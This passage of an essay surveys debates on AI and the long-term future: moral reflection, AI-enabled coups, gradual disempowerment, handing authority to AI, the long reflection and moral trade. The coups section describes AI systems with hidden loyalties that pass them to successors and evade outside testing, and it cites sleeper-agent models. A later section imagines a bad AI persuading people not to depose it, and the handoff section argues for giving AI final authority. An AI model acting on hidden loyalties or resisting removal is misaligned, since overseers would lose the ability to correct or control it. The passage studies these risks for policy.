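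Some people may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after years of careful thought you would no longer see a good reason to put your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. You would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would consider such reflection senseless, expect it to change nothing, or find their wiser self unpleasantly alien. People who mainly want what is best for themselves can ignore an aligned AI's moral conclusions even if they believe them.

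An AI could try to explain its reasoning, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest would lack most of the concepts required to follow the argument. People who already want to defer to their wiser selves could accept the conclusion on trust, but few people today seem to want to defer in this way.

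These predictions may be too pessimistic. They are about people who have never had such an adviser, and a class on meat ethics led some students to eat less meat. But acting on the AI's conclusions might require much bigger changes, especially if the moral truth is as alien as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect.

AI companies could make the advice easier to accept by training their models not to reach strange conclusions. Moorhouse and Adelstein discussed on Forethought's podcast the danger that developers could lock in something mediocre if they reject moral reasoning whenever its results seem weird to humans. Users might then follow the advice willingly, because they would have to change very little.

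## Does solving alignment make the political problem easier or harder?

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what the people directing it want, but intent alignment doesn't determine who those people will be. Obedient AI could make government far more capable if a whole electorate directed it, but it could also let a single general or chief executive who directed it rule without anyone else's help. Even a democratic government that controlled such a system would answer only to its own citizens, and everyone abroad would depend on its goodwill.

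### Taking power without other people's help

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do all these jobs would remove this check, even in established democracies. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

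A leader could openly replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about the military, where fear of a rival could push a country to deploy autonomous weapons hastily, and a head of state could insist that these weapons obey him even when his orders break the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped in the coup, so he would not need to keep anyone happy.

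AI could also have a secret loyalty. The person most likely to build one in is the head of an AI project who has already replaced the staff with obedient AI, because nobody would be left to notice. The AI workforce could then build the same loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on in turn. Researchers have already made "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use millions of copies to plan a coup and hack other people's weapons. They might not need to control many weapons, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

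The report illustrates this with a story set in 2030. The American government puts all its most advanced AI under one director, who replaces the researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He fears the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these AIs hide a loyalty to him in every later system. Testers outside the project are too far behind to detect this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the army's robots surround the White House. Intent alignment works perfectly throughout the story, and the coup would fail without it.

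Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, monitoring what they do, being open about what they can do, and protecting training from tampering by insiders. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But leaders who don't yet know which of them will end up most powerful have good reason to agree on protections now.

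Another defence is to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter suggested that companies should never produce a purely obedient model, even for internal use, and someone replied that this was plausible. Another commenter objected that an AI with its own values is hard to correct if those values are bad, whereas people can redirect an obedient one. A society that relies on its AI's values to restrain its rulers therefore has to get those values right, which brings back the philosophical problem.

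Some critics doubt that preventing coups should be a priority. Suppose that a takeover by misaligned AI would destroy all of the future's value and a takeover by a human would destroy a tenth of it. If the risk of AI takeover is 30%, a coup that eliminated this risk by ending the race to build AI would reduce the expected loss from 30% to 10%. But anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI completely, because most people would oppose the plan and could not be enlisted to supervise the AI. If the AI kept power for itself in 40% of attempts, the expected loss would be 46%. With these numbers, the critics' argument works only if the AI keeps power in fewer than about 22% of attempts. Davidson also rejects the critics' assumption that AI takeover would be worse, and has argued that rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI.

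### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose power without a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts it with older scenarios in which AI suddenly seizes control. Kulveit's group argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests mainly because they needed people to take part. A government funded by income tax gains from a school that makes its citizens more productive. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, the school would only be a cost, while another power station for data centres would bring in revenue. Leaders who kept people in their jobs anyway would lose out to rivals who used AI instead.

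Culture could change for the same reason. An ideology that led its followers to stop working or die early used to disappear along with them. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt such an ideology and stay rich and well armed. Davidson considers this one of the best points in favour of the hypothesis, although he rejects much of the rest.

Davidson's main criticism, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AI is aligned, the process would leave a few people in control rather than nobody. Wages might vanish, but people would still own the companies, and aligned AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AIs earned high wages, governments could tax most of that income and give it to humans. AI might produce nearly all films and books, but human customers would still decide which ones sold. Politicians would keep their power even after losing their reasons to care about ordinary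 citizens. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies number only a few dozen, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership is a weak protection. Someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on the state to keep enforcing their property rights, whereas a wage earner can survive the theft of their savings. People can also keep formal power while losing real control, like the British king, who has hardly any say in what the government does in his name. And leaders may knowingly let AI take over eventually in return for a century of wealth and power, especially if their rivals have made the same bargain.

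The example of the monarchy supports Davidson in one way. English kings noticed that they were losing power, since one was beheaded and another was overthrown, so rulers who still have an army will probably resist losing it. Davidson accepts that his argument is much less comforting for everyone else. If citizens have neither wages nor votes that count, it makes little difference to them whether a few dozen people remain in charge.

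Davidson also thinks society can wait, since a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and aligned AI could help. This is reasonable if people keep the power to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Unemployed citizens might well interrupt that progress by electing a government hostile to AI or rioting, but they would have to act before the state could police them without human officers.

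### How lock-in sets a deadline

Waiting is also dangerous if early decisions become permanent. Regimes have fallen because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, new technology upset the balance of power, or foreigners invaded. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill says he expects advanced AI to weaken all of these causes of change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles, to answer the usual objection that the effects of present choices will fade because no regime or ideology has ever lasted.

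A world government that wanted to preserve a constitution forever could use an AI to enforce it, as two governments might for a treaty on digital minds, and build every police and military robot to obey that AI. Storing copies of the AI in many places would protect it from accidents. MacAskill compares consulting the AI's original version to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the American Supreme Court was unsure what the Constitution meant.

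Rulers might live indefinitely. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime could also design its citizens. If most of them were AIs whose preferences it had chosen, it might not need surveillance, because they would sincerely support it. Something milder could happen in free societies. Moral progress may depend on new generations that don't fully share their parents' views, so it might end if parents could choose their children's values. People might also alter their own minds to make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable, perhaps because their friends expected it.

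Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent even without a world government. If a star system is easy to defend, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach would take only as much energy as the sun produces in minutes or hours. The first claims could therefore come soon after a surge in AI progress.

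A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start, so the point of no return could come well before anyone is able to make a regime permanent. A regime might entrench itself for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but half as risky. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the periods kept doubling but the risk stayed at 10% in each, the regime would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years.

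In a LessWrong post from the same period, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress) would begin within ten years at over one in three. He estimated that events this century will remove only about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be, and that most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

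This deadline seems tighter for politics than for philosophy. A permanent constitution needs correct answers from the start, but the lasting part could be a procedure for reflecting and changing one's mind, and a society can agree on a good procedure long before it has the answers. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a hopeful counterpart to lock-in escape velocity, in which a short period of reflection makes a longer one possible. Philosophers would then only need to make enough progress to recognise a good procedure. Political leaders would still have to prevent anyone from seizing permanent power in the meantime.

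### How aligned AI could help

Aligned AI could also remove some of the oldest obstacles to political agreement. Countries that don't trust each other to keep a deal could build their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty that neither could later break. Each side would have to verify the goals of the other's AIs by reading them from the numbers that make up the trained networks. Researchers can't do this reliably yet. If they learn how, the same methods should also expose secret loyalties in AIs, which would make coups harder.

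Negotiation could also take much less time and effort. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine enormous numbers of AI delegates searching for deals that would benefit everyone, including many that people would otherwise miss or lack the time to discuss. Davidson suggests giving each citizen an AI that represents their political interests, which might reduce the risk that officials stop listening to people whose labour they don't need.

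The same tools could have the opposite effect if other people use them. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how legislators give up power if they use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or powerful interest groups into bills, but gain some if they use it to listen to more constituents and write better laws of their own. AI makes both uses much easier and does not determine which one legislators choose.

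Abundance could make the political problem easier because people could be generous while giving up a smaller share of their wealth. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole world produces today. Even rulers who cared very little about other people might agree to pay it.

Evidence from today's billionaires counts against the stronger claim that very rich people will spend most of their money on doing good. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, but each year they give away only about 6% of what it could earn. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find very little correlation between people's wealth and the share of it they give, and suspect that within rich countries the correlation is negative. This evidence can't refute the argument, because people might become far richer than today's billionaires. But billionaires are already rich enough that most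 should have started to shift towards giving if the argument were right.

Whether 6% is enough depends on what the money is for. Ending poverty among a fixed number of people has a roughly fixed cost, so in a world a million times richer it would take a tiny part of the 6%. If decent treatment for digital minds costs 1% of what they produce, 6% would cover that too, provided the donors cared about digital minds. But if value keeps rising in proportion to resources, spending 6% well and the rest on monuments would achieve only about 6% of what was possible. Abundance therefore makes a decent future much easier to reach, but it helps much less in reaching a mostly-great one. It helps people without power only if those with power keep sharing their wealth.

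### Would a reflective dictator be good enough?

If reflection leads nearly everyone to the right values, even a dictator might produce a mostly-great future. But if it leads people in different directions, how good the future is depends almost entirely on who is in charge.

The table shows the chance that at least one person with power would reach the right values after reflection, assuming each has the same independent chance of doing so.

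| People with power | If 9 in 10 people would reach the right values | If 1 in 1,000 would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Sharing power more widely adds little if nine in ten people would arrive at the right values, but if only one in a thousand would, sharing it among 10,000 people makes it almost certain that at least one of them has the right values. That person would control only a small part of the world's resources and would have to bargain for the rest. Real elites also tend to have similar backgrounds and opinions, so a group of 10,000 would be less varied than the table assumes.

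The 90% figure is also too high for dictators, because it assumes that they would reflect, which MacAskill doubts. People often improve their moral views because others challenge them in public, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. The struggle for power tends to reward narcissism, ruthlessness and even sadism. If only one dictator in five reflected seriously, and nine in ten of those reached the right values, the chance of a good result would be 18%.

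Parts of this argument are open to doubt. Technical foresight might matter more than cruelty in a coup carried out with AI, and a wise dictator could have AI advisers argue against every decision. Even in a free society, open debate may not survive if people use AI to manipulate one another. But a dictator has to choose to be challenged, and someone who has just used AI to escape everyone else's control seems unlikely to do so. So philosophical progress doesn't make the distribution of power less important unless reflection leads nearly everyone to the right values and we can rely on rulers to reflect.

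### Should AI have the final say?

Another way to avoid a bad human ruler is handoff, which means giving AI systems final authority over important collective decisions. Adelstein, the blogger who is hopeful about AI philosophers, said on Forethought's podcast that handoff is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks locking in present human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that letting the future drift would be barely better. He would rather build AIs that reason carefully about ethics and let them decide.

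In Forethought's newsletter, he argues that such AIs would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit terrible wrongs. They could also make hard decisions fast enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion. On the podcast, he and Moorhouse discussed several forms that handoff could take, from voters electing an AI ("President Claude") to people gradually losing power without deciding to give it up.

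An obvious objection to handoff is that it takes away people's right to govern themselves. Adelstein replies that keeping power with humans would exclude far more beings. If ten billion humans lived alongside a trillion digital minds that deserved the vote, a human monopoly on power would exclude about 99% of the electorate. The democratic principle behind the objection would then favor handoff. But this argument assumes that digital minds would deserve votes, and it overlooks how easily their makers could win elections by creating large numbers of loyal voters.

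Moorhouse's doubt that AIs can reliably grade one another's moral reasoning is also a reason not to give them the final say. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked which independent body would check AIs for changes in their values, or for agreement between models that merely reflects shared errors. The same reader argued that an AI with no body and no fear of extinction can't appreciate what is at stake. This is less convincing than the point about checking, because having a lot at stake can also distort moral judgement, as it did for slaveholders.

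People could ask the AI to pursue either what is objectively good or what they would want after reflection. Adelstein leans towards the objectively good and expects the two to coincide in the end. But if there are no objective moral truths, the AI would have no objective good to discover, and if people's reflections lead them to different conclusions, someone must choose whose reflections count. In that case, the people who write the AI's instructions would decide before handoff whose intent it should follow.

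### Could people take power back?

Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed whether people should keep the ability to reverse a handoff or "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A permanent handoff would protect a wise AI from foolish or selfish humans, but it would make any mistake in the AI's values permanent.

Whether the handoff should be reversible depends on how well people could tell a good AI from a bad one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI's values are good, so a permanent handoff goes well 80% of the time. Suppose also that taking power back always rescues people from a bad AI and always ruins what a good one would have achieved. If people would depose half of bad AIs and 5% of good ones, a reversible handoff goes well 86% of the time. If they would depose 30% of good ones, perhaps because good moral advice often sounds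 strange, the figure falls to 66%. With these numbers, reversibility helps only if people are more than four times as likely to depose a bad AI as a good one.

People who deposed a good AI by mistake might later change their minds, which is a reason to favour reversibility. But a bad AI could be very good at persuading people to keep it, and people might find it hard to manage without an AI that ran the economy and the army.

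People might also hand over power without admitting it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a scenario in which an army of superintelligent AIs in 2028 must obey a human oversight committee. The humans are formally in control, but the AIs make almost all the most important decisions. A commenter on that piece gave a subtler example, in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on briefings and analysis from an AI. A law that reserved all final decisions for humans would permit both arrangements.

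### The dispute of November 2026

Handoff became a public controversy on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios reported on attitudes inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, sources told Axios that some employees associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Rivals had already criticised such views. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote on 22 November that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

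Anthropic disputed the report. Its spokesperson said Amodei had repeatedly called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions. He doubted that claim, but said people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it were true.

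Adelstein's case for handing control to AI depends on AI making better decisions than people, and the main disagreement is over whether that would be enough. Someone who values self-government only for its results should accept the handoff once the AI is clearly wiser, but someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves can agree that the AI is wiser and still refuse. Evidence about how well AI reasons can't settle this disagreement, which is about what is valuable.

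Amodei also distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he is happy for AI to do on its own. This distinction may explain why he told The New York Times in February that people would want to turn some "life-critical" decisions over to AI. It fits less well with his prediction in late 2024 that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around, although he could have predicted this without wanting it. According to The Straits Times, he didn't address either remark in his reply.

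Amodei in turn accused his rivals of promising to keep humans in charge while selling products that automate just as much. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he wants governments, companies, individuals and society at large to decide together how much AI may do alone in each use.

Building AI is the hardest case for his distinction. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and Amodei said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. Writing software sounds like a task rather than an act of government, but an AI that designs its successors also influences what they will value and whom they will obey. If those successors later run armies and ministries, shaping them is a political decision.

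## Can good institutions make up for moral disagreement?

People with different values will have to make political decisions about AI together, and they may still disagree when those decisions become permanent. Several philosophers have therefore looked for arrangements that could lead to a good future even if no one has yet settled what a good future is. Some would delay irreversible decisions until people have thought for much longer, and others would let people with different values trade with each other.

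### The long reflection

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humanity first reaches existential security by lowering the risk of destroying itself or its prospects and keeping that risk low. He compares this to putting out a fire and then installing alarms and sprinklers. In the second phase, the long reflection, people work out what the best future would be, and in the third they bring it about. Ord thinks later generations can handle the second phase, but only people alive now can secure the first.

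MacAskill described a similar plan in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. Since civilisation might last for billions of years, he compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. Meanwhile, society would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, empathy and cooperation. AI systems could offer moral arguments, but people would judge the arguments, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient superintelligence to work out what is right and then do it, because that would close off every other option.

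The long reflection mainly preserves the ability to choose differently later. In passages from his book *The Precipice* (2020) that MichaelA quotes, Ord suggests "minimising lock-in" as a guiding principle. But he notes that some options, most clearly deliberate extinction, would destroy all the others if anyone took them. He would delay such options or require a large supermajority for them, as many constitutions do for amendments, but he would not ban them forever.

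Ord thinks people can do important things before they finish the reflection, as long as they are confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step. He guesses that the reflection would take centuries or more, and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for generations while ordinary life continued.

### Who would make everyone wait?

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 blog post. He objects that only a world government could stop everyone from making irreversible changes for so long, and that the result would be stagnation.

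Ord's comparison with the Renaissance partly addresses this, because most art, medicine and engineering could continue. But someone would have to decide which changes were irreversible and then monitor everyone able to make one. A single group that sent spacecraft to claim other galaxies could end the wait for everyone. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that someone broke the agreement, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

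A reader of MichaelA's collection thought a totalitarian world government could enforce the wait, but assumed nobody intended this. MichaelA replied that humanity would have to learn to restrain dangerous groups anyway, to survive long enough for the reflection to begin.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argues that the main problem with the long reflection is that people can't reach safety first and leave the big political choices until later, because reaching safety requires making those choices. To remove the danger of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to live under such an order is the kind of question the long reflection is supposed to consider. MacAskill also hopes that people will have become more intelligent by the time of the reflection, but whether to alter human nature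 is another question it is supposed to consider.

Stocker doubts that the reflection would last either. About 500 generations would have to give up possible gains for people they would never meet. If the first group to settle space would gain a great deal, each group also has a reason to leave before the others, especially if it expects another group to cheat.

His argument is convincing against a strict sequence in which people settle philosophical questions before making political decisions. It is weaker if people can reach safety through reversible steps, such as arms treaties that expire unless countries renew them. Ord also accepts that people would have to lock in a few things, above all a commitment to avoid catastrophe, to keep everything else open, and that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is secure. So a society would need at least provisional answers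 to some moral and political questions before the long reflection could start.

A much shorter reflection would be easier to protect, and Stocker considers whether computers could shorten it by doing the thinking. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many (10⁴²) every second. But people would still have to decide who should build and control such a machine. More computation also might not produce agreement, given the reasons to doubt that reflection leads people to the same moral view. Stocker himself suspects that some good values conflict so deeply that no single way of organising society could be best.

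Lukas Gloor questions the common argument that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. He argues that this works only if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, and in that case most of the terrible outcomes will already have been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where such people never get control. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering therefore gains less from keeping humanity's options open than the common argument implies.

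### Would it just be politics?

Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, asked him whether the long reflection might look less like philosophy and more like present-day politics, which is often tribal. Ord agreed that this was a real challenge. He called current political debate very poor and said the reflection would have to meet a much higher standard. It should aim for conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, whereas a political fight usually stops at a point that reflects each side's current power.

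He explained that his three phases describe what humanity would do if it could act as one agent, and that he expected the reality to involve fights. But he saw some hope because philosophers and writers had already begun to discuss the ideal future, and hardly anyone was fighting over it yet. People might have a quiet period for careful thought before they realised they could act on their conclusions. If some disagreements could not be resolved, the aim would be the best compromise available.

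This is an honest answer, but it explains only what a good reflection would achieve, not why powerful people would take part in one. The quiet period also requires that the conclusions not yet affect anyone's power or profits. When AI executives argued in November 2026 about whether machines should govern, they were already competing for customers and political favour.

### Viatopia

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill proposed a more general goal. A "viatopia" is a stage at which society is on course to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own ideals, nobody can impose theirs on others, and anyone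 can leave.

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines viatopia more exactly in a footnote, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This is much more demanding than survival. A society that was certain to survive but on course to achieve 10% of the possible value would fall far short.

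Under this definition, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would also qualify, since its expected value is 60%. Few people would call that a safe position from which to choose a future. MacAskill says a viatopia would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, but the definition doesn't require it.

MacAskill's list builds on the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debates so that better arguments win over time.

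### Popper and the correction of mistakes

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and then try to build it. MacAskill rejects this because past utopias usually look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society. Those who try have to concentrate power, and they tend to silence the critics who could point out their mistakes. If reformers change one institution at a time, they can see what each change does and reverse it if necessary. Popper valued democracy largely because it lets citizens remove bad rulers without violence, which they can do without agreeing on who would rule best.

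MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform has a lot in its favour but will not be enough when superintelligence arrives and society faces many huge problems at once. Society will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to prepare better. He thinks solving problems one by one gives no guidance on this choice, and might lead people to take quick benefits that make the long-run future worse.

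The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are closer to Popper's view. According to the summary of their podcast interview in Forethought's *ForeWord*, they think that free markets and democratic government may already provide most of what we need to govern the far future. They prefer marginal improvements to existing institutions, and warn that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal but risk becoming illiberal in practice. Hanson's worry about enforcement is one reason to take this warning seriously.

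Popper's method works only when people can notice a mistake and undo it. Citizens notice when a tax ruins their businesses, and they can vote to repeal it. But they may not notice that a new kind of digital mind is suffering if its makers trained it not to complain, and nobody can call back a spacecraft that is already on its way to another galaxy. Popper's own reasoning supports waiting before launching the spacecraft, because a step that nobody can reverse is not piecemeal, however small it looks. Creating digital minds calls for more than waiting, since people can't correct an error they can't detect.

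### Is viatopia easier to agree on?

People with different goals often want the same means. A religious community and a group of hedonists could both want peace, knowledge and time to think, so they should find it easier to agree on a viatopia than on a utopia.

David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asked why people who are so bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. One answer is that people have more experience with means than with ideal societies. Historians can study which constitutions prevented civil wars, for example, but have no perfect civilisation to study. This experience may still be a poor guide to a world of superintelligent machines. Mathers also noticed that MacAskill's list didn't mention concentrated power, which many people would consider the most important danger.

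The goods on the list can also conflict. Faster AI progress might bring abundance sooner but also raise the risk of catastrophe. Everyone may want both abundance and safety, but they will disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Someone who thinks preventing a person's death from cancer matters more than creating future people will accept more risk than a total utilitarian. MacAskill raises this choice as an objection to piecemeal reform, and a list of goods that everybody wants doesn't settle it either.

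Another commenter, Simon, suggested that well-regulated markets could be a viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone having to define it. He first wrote that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replied that the relevant theorem shows only that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. That can be true of a world in which billions of people are poor. A government may have to redistribute a great deal of wealth to reach a good outcome, and Simon accepted this. So even people who want to leave the future to the market need a view about who should own what at the start.

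### Trading instead of agreeing

Moral trade lets people benefit from their moral differences without resolving them. They make an exchange that each thinks will make the world better. In an example from Forethought's essay on convergence, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

The gains from trade could be enormous in space. Suppose two groups each own half of every one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The first group wants only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. The second group are total utilitarians, who value every galaxy equally. If each group uses its own half, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they trade, the first group can have the whole Milky Way and the second can have every other galaxy. The first group gets 100% of what it wants and the second gets 99.999999995%.

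This can work even if one group is much smaller. If the utilitarians owned only 1% of each galaxy, they could offer their share of the Milky Way for the rest of the universe, which the larger group doesn't want. Their share of the universe would rise from 1% to nearly 100%. In practice, the larger group might realise how much the utilitarians wanted the deal and ask for more.

People can also trade because they differ in what kinds of star systems they prefer, how patient they are, or how much risk they will accept. A cautious group could swap distant galaxies, which aliens may already occupy, for fewer galaxies closer to home.

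Now suppose that both groups have resource-hungry aims. One wants to fill every galaxy with bliss and the other with wisdom, and each considers the other's galaxies worthless. Trade can't help them unless they find a use for galaxies that both value. If they split the galaxies evenly and pursue their own ideals, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling them all. If a society of blissful sages is worth 60% as much to each group as its own ideal, both can get 60% by filling every galaxy with such societies. If it is worth only 40% as much, they do better to split the galaxies.

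Even a perfect hybrid would only double what two equal groups get. With a hundred groups, the possible gain is a hundredfold, but one kind of society would have to be nearly ideal according to a hundred moral views. Forethought adds that similar views can be the hardest to combine. Two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

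If the correct view is linear, the share of resources its holders start with is therefore crucial. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. Suppose that one person in a thousand holds the correct view, and that people with linear preferences buy nearly all the distant galaxies. By this guess, people with the correct view would get about 1% of those galaxies, which is ten times their share of the population but still far too little for a mostly-great future.

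Timing also matters. People who are poor by cosmic standards might happily give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they have everything they need, any remaining wishes may be for more galaxies, and those wishes will be much harder to satisfy.

### Threats

The ability to make binding deals also lets people make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. In an ordinary trade, each party offers something the other wants. Alice instead offers to refrain from harm she would have no reason to cause if Bob didn't care about animals.

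If people carry out even a few threats, the damage could cancel most of the good. Suppose 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats, and a unit of harm counts 100 times as much as a unit of good. The good uses contribute 99 and the threats subtract 100, so the total is −1, slightly worse than extinction. If only 0.5% went to carrying out threats and the rest to good uses, the total would be 49.5, just below the level of a mostly-great future.

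People can accept a ratio as high as 100 without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness. Creating intense suffering might take far fewer resources than creating anything equally good. On views that cap the value of good and bad things separately, even a tiny fraction of resources could do nearly all the possible damage.

Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. Bob may give in, and then Alice will spend his resources on things he considers worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right moral view would be less willing to threaten others, so those people might lose most of what they own to people with fewer scruples. They think society should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that means giving up a lot, but they aren't sure that the different groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such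 a system would last. They admit they haven't studied the problem in depth. Few people write about it publicly, partly because the ideas could help someone make threats.

### Bans and concentrated power

A majority can also vote to block valuable trades. Suppose a project would benefit one person in a group of 100 by $100 and harm each of the other 99 by $0.50. The total benefit is about twice the total harm, but the majority would vote to ban the project. If the law allowed deals, the person who benefits could pay each of the others $1, twice what they lose, and still gain $1.

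If people can sell their consent, some might support bans they don't care about just so that others will pay them to stop, which would be another kind of threat. A law could prevent this by giving people a right to use their own resources as they like. But that right would need exceptions, since most people would not want to let someone use a galaxy for torture. Lawmakers would then have to distinguish torture from uses that are merely strange.

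Concentrated power also makes trade less useful, because nobody can trade on behalf of a moral view if no one who owns resources holds it.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A different kind of moral trade could help people with aims that need a lot of resources. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a February 2026 Forethought essay by Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, describes it. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman made the basic point in 1962 when he wrote that many people might be willing to help the poor if everyone else did too, but would give less without that assurance.

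In the essay's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each owner cares a thousand times as much about their own copies as about the shared good, and not at all about other people's copies. If we count a galaxy of the shared good as 1 unit, each owner faces these possibilities.

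| What happens | Value to one owner |
|---|---|
| Every owner makes copies | 1,000 |
| Every owner makes the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| This owner makes copies and all the others make the shared good | 1,000,999 |

Everyone would be a thousand times better off, by their own standards, if they all made the shared good. But each owner does slightly better by making copies, whatever the others do. Unless they can make a binding agreement, they will all make copies.

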